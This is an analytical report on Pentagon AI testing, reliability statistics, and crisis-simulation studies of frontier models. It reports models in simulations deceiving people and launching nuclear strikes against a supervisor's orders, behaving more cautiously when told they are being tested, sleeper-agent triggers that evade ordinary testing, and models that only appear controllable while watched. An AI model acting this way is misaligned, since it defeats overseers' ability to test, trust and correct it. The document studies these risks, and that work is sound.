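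Gallego (2026) worried that rewriting the weapons directive in 90 days would leave no time to study the effects. He asked in his letter how the department would reduce the risks of any revision that "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation," and whether its new autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. A short deadline doesn't necessarily weaken the rule, and officials could have used the revision to clarify how the directive applies to AI that advises. But the deadline makes it harder to consult the people who would notice a mistake in the draft.

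### Thirty days and a smaller testing office

Authorizations to operate usually take three to six months, too long to meet Hegseth's January goal of fielding new models within 30 days of their public release. His remedy was a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

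Directive 3000.09 and the 2024 testing manual are department policies, not laws, so the board could presumably waive parts of both. Liang reports that the Senate committee's defense bill would write the directive's existing review process into law and add criteria for testing. The review itself would change little, but the board could no longer waive it.

There is a reasonable case that fast approval improves reliability. New models usually make fewer mistakes than old ones, so a soldier who waits six months for approval gets worse answers in the meantime. Delay may also push people toward unapproved tools. Shanahan was sure in 2025 that Pentagon staff were already using commercial models without permission. By the time a model has been public for 30 days, millions of people have tried it and found some of its faults.

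A month of public use can replace some general testing, but it reveals little about military tasks, because the public will not have tried the model on a classified network or against an enemy's deception. The 30-day aim would work best if the Pentagon released new models quickly for office work but held them back from targeting until testers had finished. Hegseth's order, as Holland & Knight summarizes it, does not make that distinction.

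Congress created the office of the director of operational test and evaluation in the 1980s to judge independently whether weapons work. Khlaaf said in 2025 that the Defense Department had recently halved the office's size. The budget request for the next fiscal year would cut its funding by two-thirds, Liang reports, even though the Senate committee wants the office to verify that autonomous weapons and military AI work in realistic conditions.

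Testing continues despite these cuts because the military services do most of it themselves. The central office sets standards, approves plans for major programs and judges the results. The cuts mainly reduce review by people who don't report to the program they are judging. If the department were becoming stricter about reliability, its testing staff should have grown along with its use of AI. Instead, the testing office shrank while use of GenAI.mil grew from 800,000 users in its first weeks to more than 2 million in a single later week.

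### How many tests are enough

If a model fails at a task with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers who see none can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any failure rate that would have made that result less than 5 percent likely. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives an upper bound of about 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is close to −3. Testers who want to show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 tries therefore need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the number of trials they need rises by more than half.

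| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

A maximum failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is not too strict a standard. If 2 million people each asked one question in a week, that rate would still produce 200 failures. That may be acceptable for formatting memos, but not for identifying buildings to bomb. Existing military tests are much too small to show that a model meets this standard. Even a perfect score on the 519 questions of ARMOR 2025, a test of military rules, would only show that the error rate is below about 0.6 percent.

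The clean-run test can also reject models that exceed the requirement. A model that fails once in 20,000 tries is twice as good as required, but it would complete 30,000 trials without a failure only 22 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of passing, it would have to fail only about once in 585,000 tries. A supplier facing this test might reasonably ask for more trials with a few failures allowed.

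A 30-day deadline does not by itself rule out serious testing with short questions. If an expert needs five minutes to check each answer, 30,000 answers take 2,500 hours, which 15 people could finish in about a month. The testers would need to have their questions ready and start on the day of release.

Open-ended tasks take much longer to check. If reviewing a plan for moving a brigade's supplies takes four hours, reviewing 30,000 plans takes 120,000 hours, or about 60 years of one person's work. Experts may also disagree about whether a plan failed. An agent has more chances to fail because it carries out a task in many steps. If each of 50 steps independently fails once in 10,000 tries, and one failure ruins the result, the whole task fails about once in 200 tries.

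Testers could use another model as the grader, but they would have to allow for its mistakes. If it catches only 80 percent of failures, 30,000 trials with no detected failures show a failure rate below 1 in 8,000, not 1 in 10,000.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Suppose the 30,000 questions are 300 situations, each reworded 100 times, and the model gets either all versions of a situation right or all of them wrong. The testers then have 300 independent trials, and a run with no failures shows only that the failure rate is below 1 percent. An enemy will also look for inputs that cause failures. Once it finds a camouflage pattern that makes the model mistake a tank for a truck, it can paint that pattern on every tank, and the average failure rate from the test is no longer a good guide to how often the model will fail in use.

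Khlaaf warns of an extreme case called a sleeper agent, a model that misbehaves only in response to a particular trigger. If the trigger is an unusual phrase, 30,000 ordinary questions will almost certainly not contain it. Asking more ordinary questions would not help, so testers would have to inspect the model or its training data.

### Testing a product that keeps changing

A missile design may stay in service for decades, so one expensive series of tests can support years of use, but a lab may replace its AI model several times a year. If the department adopted a new model every month and tested each from scratch, it would need 360,000 trials a year to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 on a single task. Results from the old model are some evidence about a similar new one, but judging how strong that evidence is requires knowing what the developer changed.

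Rerunning the same questions takes little effort and would catch many new faults, but it becomes less useful once the lab has seen the questions. The 2025 contracts allowed the department to give the labs test datasets for military tasks, and a dataset that a lab uses to improve its model is no longer an independent test of that model. The department would need to keep some questions secret and write new ones regularly.

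A model's behavior can also change without retraining. In 2025 xAI's Grok praised Adolf Hitler, and Khlaaf attributed the episode to a change in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator adds to every conversation. An approval of the trained model alone would not have covered such a change.

Directive 3000.09 requires the services to test any change made to a weapon after its initial operational testing. If new algorithms take an autonomous weapon beyond what officials approved, senior officials must review it again before development and once more before fielding. Under these rules, a weapon that depended on a frontier model could hardly receive a new one every month unless officials decided that the changes were minor. The Defense Department would otherwise have to relax either the 30-day aim or the directive for weapons.

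Program managers can reduce the amount of testing by relying less on the model. If a human reviewer catches nine out of ten of its errors, a model that fails once in 1,000 tries gives a combined failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and testers need about 3,000 clean trials of the model instead of 30,000. But they also have to measure the reviewer's catch rate under realistic time pressure, because a tired officer checking the 200th target of the night may miss more errors.

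### Other buyers and outside audits

Business customers' testing demands fall between those of consumers and the military. Companies buying AI commonly ask about data security, privacy and downtime, and they may test the model on their own documents. Guarantees of accuracy are much rarer. When DefenseScoop asked about testing for the military in 2025, an Anthropic official cited the company's own safety testing, public rankings for resisting manipulation and avoiding made-up answers, and certification under ISO/IEC 42001. That international standard covers how a company manages its AI work and does not measure how often its model is wrong. A bank would receive the same kind of evidence.

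Some civilian buyers set stricter testing requirements than the military sets for chatbots. Aviation regulators expect failures that could destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing that through testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, so manufacturers also analyze each part and install backups that are unlikely to fail together. A frontier model is much harder to analyze part by part. The danger of a task therefore predicts the strictness of testing better than whether the buyer is military. A military office that uses a model to summarize regulations may need less reliability than a hospital that uses it to check drug doses.

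Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report from that month. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on September 29. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, 2027.

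The audits could partly answer Khlaaf's objection that labs report on the dangers of their own products, but much depends on what the auditors may examine and whether anyone outside the company sees their findings. An auditor who checks internal controls might find that a lab skipped its own safety tests before a release, but would probably not discover that the model misreads satellite photographs, since that takes military data and people who know what the photographs show. The companies also choose and presumably pay their auditors. The same arrangement in financial auditing has sometimes made auditors reluctant to report bad news.

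The accord is weak evidence that military customers demand reliability, because it covers labs' work for all customers. Meta and Nvidia also signed it, although neither sells the Defense Department a frontier chatbot under the 2025 awards.

### Controllable models and aligned models

NSPM-11 calls for operators to be able to monitor, correct and steer a model, and people who work on AI safety want the same. For example, an operator who notices that an agent is deleting the wrong files should be able to stop it. Directive 3000.09 similarly calls for AI that people can switch off when it behaves in unintended ways.

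Whether a steerable model is also well aligned depends on what it is supposed to be aligned with. Hegseth's January memorandum used "alignment" to mean roughly doing what users intend, which makes a steerable model close to an aligned one. Others use the word for a model whose conduct is acceptable to the people it affects as well as to its operator. If an officer told a perfectly steerable model to write a report on an air strike and leave out the civilian deaths, it would write the false report. It would still meet the memorandum's definition of reliability, because it would have performed as required, without failure.

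In the memorandum, Trump says that commanders and agency heads remain responsible for obeying the law. This has advantages, because a court-martial can try an officer but nobody can punish a model, and a model that overrode its users whenever it disapproved of them would also be dangerous. But the safeguard disappears when the commander is the one breaking the law. A model that refused to falsify a report would provide a second check, though the department could call that refusal a loss of steerability under its own rules.

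Control is most valuable when nobody is sure that a model is aligned. If an agent pursues a goal its developers did not intend, monitoring gives them a chance to stop it before it does much harm. But a model can look controllable only because it behaves well while people are watching. Even if a stop command works in all of 30,000 trials, testers will have learned little about what the model does when nobody thinks to use the command.

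## How frontier models perform in military tests and deployments

The results of the Defense Department's own model tests are not public. Outside researchers have put publicly available models into simulated crises and recorded the models' choices. These simulations show how consistent a model's advice is, but they reveal much less about how a tool built on that model performs in an operations center.

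### Crisis simulations

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an early study, tested five models by having eight copies of the same model each govern a fictional nation for 14 simulated days. Each copy chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear strikes. The team ran the simulation ten times for each model in each of three starting situations. Every model escalated at first, and none significantly de-escalated over the two weeks, even when the simulation began without a conflict.

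In the war game, GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in about 0.2 percent of their actions, and a raw version of GPT-4, without the safety training that customers' models receive, did so in about 7 percent. That training may therefore also restrain models in war games. But the raw version had not been trained to follow instructions either, so some of its strikes may have been the result of confusion.

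*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts, who worked in 48 teams to handle a fictional clash between American and Chinese vessels near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each played the same game 80 times in each configuration. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose ten and GPT-4o nine, so the newer models were no closer to the experts. The models' choices also did not differ significantly when the researchers described the simulated players as pacifists rather than as aggressive sociopaths. An officer who used such a model to rehearse an enemy's decisions might therefore get similar decisions whatever kind of enemy the officer described.

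Better reasoning does not seem to have prevented dangerous behavior. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), an advocacy paper, summarizes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 later models, including OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini. In simulations, the models took catastrophic actions and deceived people without being told to, and launched nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's orders.

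In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, so they could bluff. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, but in two of these, a random accident built into the simulation had pushed GPT-5.2 beyond the step it chose. No model chose any of the eight concessions available.

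In Payne's war games, GPT-5.2 looked cautious when there was no deadline and lost every game to the other models. When there was a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won three quarters of them. An evaluator who tested it only without deadlines would have badly misjudged how it behaves under one. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

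A team from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, a company that builds AI tools for the military, tested models with single questions instead of games. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios. Varying the country and the wording produced 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model. No model chose to use them in more than 2 percent.

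Models used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of Payne's games but chose them in under 2 percent of their answers to Jensen and colleagues, partly because a game offers many chances to use a weapon. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices, counting both sides. If each choice independently had a 1.9 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, the highest rate that Jensen and colleagues measured, about 45 percent of games would include one. Payne's rules presumably explain the rest of the gap, because models played to win against an opponent that was also escalating. Neither number measures how often these models would recommend nuclear weapons to a real government.

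### The same question asked again

A staff officer can adjust for a model that is always a little too aggressive more easily than for one that gives different advice when asked the same question again, especially since most people ask only once.

*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) tested five models on questions they answered in their own words. All five contradicted themselves far more than differences in phrasing could explain. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent. The models were more consistent when asked how to respond to one specific incident, probably because there were fewer sensible answers.

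Newer models still answer inconsistently. In the tests by Jensen and colleagues, a model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 percent of escalation prompts. On 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear option in at least one run and a non-nuclear option in another. The team shuffled the answer options each time, but this probably explains little of the variation, since the models showed only a slight preference for any position in the list. Gemini was the most consistent model on these prompts, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

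Small changes to a prompt can greatly affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country whose enemy could not retaliate, and ran each version 30 times. In one scenario, the country was about to win without a strike. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recommended one fairly often in English, but never in Japanese. Adding only an instruction to reason in English more than doubled the English rate. Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models refused when asked directly about a nuclear strike. A refusal therefore reveals little about what a model would advise if asked another way.

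In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100 in 32 scenarios, ten times each. Half of the prompts began with "You are tested for alignment with human values," and the prompts were otherwise identical. All 20 models were less willing to start a war when the prompt included that sentence. The chance of success had the most influence on 17 models when the sentence was absent, while civilian casualties had the most influence on 12 when it was included.

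| What changed | Who was tested | Result before | Result after | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese prompt instead of English | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Needless strike in 40% of runs | 0% | Touchent |
| Added order to reason in English | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Needless strike in 40% of runs | 93% | Touchent |
| Scenario with a deadline | GPT-5.2 | Tactical nuclear use in 17% of games | 100% | Payne |
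| Added sentence about a test | Average of 20 models | Willingness of 20.7 out of 100 | 7.3 | Chupilkin |
| Advising North Korea instead of the United States | Average of eight models | Nuclear option in 10% of answers | 31% | Jensen and colleagues |

Some of these shifts may be reasonable, because North Korea and the United States have different nuclear policies and a good adviser would take that into account. A change of advice caused by the language the model reasons in is much harder to defend.

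Chupilkin concludes only that the models' answers depended on whether they were told about the test, not that the models were deceiving anyone. His result matters most for military approval, because if a model can distinguish a formal evaluation from ordinary work, testers may approve a model that is less cautious when officers later use it. Evaluators can reduce this risk by making test prompts look like everyday requests.

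### From a simulation to a deployed tool

Most of these studies cast the model as a national leader, or as that leader's adviser, in a nuclear crisis. Militaries would more often use a model to help a staff. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of US European Command supplying a model with data on Russian troop movements and asking for ways to deter an attack. The staff would then discuss the suggestions and reject some. Jensen and colleagues leave it to future research whether a model's leanings change people's final decisions.

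The deployed system also differs from the public model inside it. It has its own standing instructions, documents and software tools, and a government version may have been trained differently. *WARBENCH* (2026) comes somewhat closer to field conditions by testing nine models with degraded information and in versions compressed to run on limited hardware. It found that degraded information and compression both strongly affected reliability. But nobody can calculate from such a test how often an analyst on a classified network gets bad advice.

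Most crisis scenarios have no correct answer. The law-of-war questions that Johns and colleagues wrote do, so a tester can count mistakes. Jensen and colleagues had neither an answer key nor human answers for comparison, so they cannot say whether recommending a nuclear option 23 percent of the time is too often. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) offers a way to make that human comparison by giving models the same briefings and choices as people who took part in crisis training exercises.

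The inconsistency is more likely to carry over because it does not depend on how realistic the crisis is, though how much carries over will vary with the task. The same eight models gave consistent answers on 99 percent of prompts about whether a country should build nuclear weapons. A buyer who wants consistent advice on supply routes would have to test the model on questions about supply routes, asking each one several times.

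### GenAI.mil and Maven

Most of the department's use of these models does not resemble a nuclear crisis. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. It had 80,000 users at launch and 1.5 million daily users by mid-June, according to *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026). The word "daily" is doubtful, because two weeks later *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported almost 1.7 million users. If both figures were right, nearly nine in ten users would have logged on every day.

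In late September, Graham reported that GenAI.mil had more than 2 million users in one week. By then, about half a million people counted as "power users" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Some 3 million service members and civilian workers can use the platform, and on August 31 the department also gave them ChatGPT and Grok (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*).

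The military uses frontier models mostly for paperwork. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes document-heavy tasks in planning, policy, logistics and administration, including filling out travel forms. Officials have also boasted of using the portal to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). Mistakes in these reports would not directly kill anyone, but they could mislead Congress, which relies on the reports to oversee the military.

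User counts measure how many people use the platform, not how good its answers are. One anonymous official told Vincent that staff must run work through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office. A rule like that raises the count even if the answers are poor. The official who worked faster with a personal Claude subscription could not build agents on GenAI.mil, yet in July the platform's task force was teaching sailors at Pearl Harbor to build them. Access may have differed between offices, or the official may have wanted agents that could do more.

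Palantir's Maven Smart System is closer to combat. In September Emil Michael said that all Maven work had moved off Claude "months ago" and named ChatGPT and Grok as models that its users had tried. The preference he reported is the main public evidence of how the new models perform in Maven.

### What is known about the operations of 2026

Defense One (2026) noted in February that the department does not say exactly how it uses frontier models. Defense One counted two generative models on classified networks, Claude and a less advanced one. Public information about Claude's use in operations comes from official remarks, press reports and claims from unnamed people. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) covers the best-known case, the Maduro raid.

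| Claim | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Models help combine intelligence and predict what may happen in a conflict | Michael | Official, on the record |
| The military used "advanced AI tools" in the war with Iran | US military, through Fox News | Official confirmation |
| The military used Claude in the Maduro raid | Axios | Press reporting |
| Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks on Iran in 24 hours | NOTUS | Press reporting |
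| An Anthropic executive raised concerns after the raid | The Pentagon | Anthropic denies it |

None of these claims shows whether the model's output was correct. "Use" in the raid could mean that Claude summarized reports the night before or that it helped choose a route. Because Claude's contribution is unknown, the raid's success is very weak evidence that the model is reliable. The same caution applies to failures, such as the mistaken strike on the Iranian girls' school.

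### What officials praise

Hegseth told Anthropic at a February 24 meeting that Claude had "exquisite capabilities," according to an account the government did not dispute. Around the same time, an anonymous senior official said that competing models were "just behind" for specialized government work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). On February 27, Hegseth announced that the department would move to "a better and more patriotic service."

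By September Michael was reporting that Maven's users preferred ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than either. The comparison was probably unfair to Claude, though rival models may well have overtaken it in seven months. The department was removing Claude rather than upgrading it, so users were likely comparing a new ChatGPT with an old Claude. Michael was also defending a switch he had helped bring about, and relaying the opinions of people he did not name.

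Michael also spoke about keeping up with the newest models, saying that relying on one supplier had been a mistake because its model might not have "kept up with the frontier." The department's announcement of ChatGPT Mil, the military version of ChatGPT, promised a "familiar commercial experience." The department also considers whether suppliers are willing to accept its terms. MeriTalk quotes Michael as saying that the whole industry agrees it must serve the department in the same way, "except for one."

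Michael did not say that ChatGPT made fewer mistakes about targets or answered more consistently. The comments fit the prediction that defense buyers reward capability. They are weaker evidence against the prediction about reliability, since an official may not tell reporters what the department's testers found.

### Looking for a model rejected as unreliable

The best-documented delays and removals of models at the department have explanations other than the models' mistakes, so they don't support the prediction about reliability.

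In December 2025, officials said that ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon join Gemini on GenAI.mil. ChatGPT took almost nine months to arrive, and Tucker attributes months of that to security testing. The contract dispute kept Claude off the platform and also led to its removal from Maven.

One passage in Michael's March memorandum on Anthropic comes closest to rejecting a model as unreliable. He warned of "drift," meaning that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by the company. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that a deployed Claude model is static and cannot degrade or change by itself. The government also did not explain in its record why testing each new model before deployment would fail to reveal drift or hidden biases.

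A military could easily have rejected a model, or several versions of one, without the public knowing. The lab would have no reason to announce it, and the department might classify the details.

The lawsuits are more informative than this silence. The government had a strong reason to show the judges an example of Claude giving dangerously wrong advice, but it relied instead on refusals, the dispute over terms and its distrust of the company. It could have shown the judges classified evidence in private, so secrecy may not explain why it offered no such example.

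Reliability may matter more later. Michael told a conference in the spring that the idea was to offer the department several models, "and then maybe you narrow them over time," MeriTalk reported. If officials do drop a model, their reasons will be better evidence than their comments so far on speed or preference.

### Whether failures reach the developer

Anthropic could not see the department's prompts to Claude, so it depended on others to report the model's mistakes. The district court's order describes one way this feedback reached the company. Before each new model goes into use, evaluators give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its responses with those of people and with a baseline. Anthropic then responds to the department's feedback and requests.

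Developers learn of mistakes less directly after deployment, because a user must notice and report each one and the department or an integrator must forward the report. Suppose users notice half of a model's errors and report a tenth of those, and the department or integrator forwards half of the reports. The developer would then hear about one error in 40.

Developers hear about refusals more easily, as they did from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They may never hear about a wrong answer that sounds right. Anthropic's positive feedback from government customers may mean that Claude worked very well, or that its users missed the errors. Someone who asks a question only once also can't know whether a second try would have produced the opposite advice. The department could find such cases by running a sample of old prompts several times, and could send them to the developer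 with the secrets removed.

OpenAI may learn more, since it runs its own classifiers on classified work and its contract provides for engineers at military commands. But a classifier designed to detect misuse will not flag a bad estimate of troop strength. The engineers are more likely to learn of the mistake, if the officers they work with find it.

A developer can also ask how its model was used, and one that cannot see the prompts has few other ways to find out. According to Michael's account in Fortune, Anthropic asked Palantir after the Maduro raid whether its AI had played a part. But Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's questioning of Claude's use in an operation among the reasons to exclude the company. Other labs might now hesitate to ask how their models performed in a raid.
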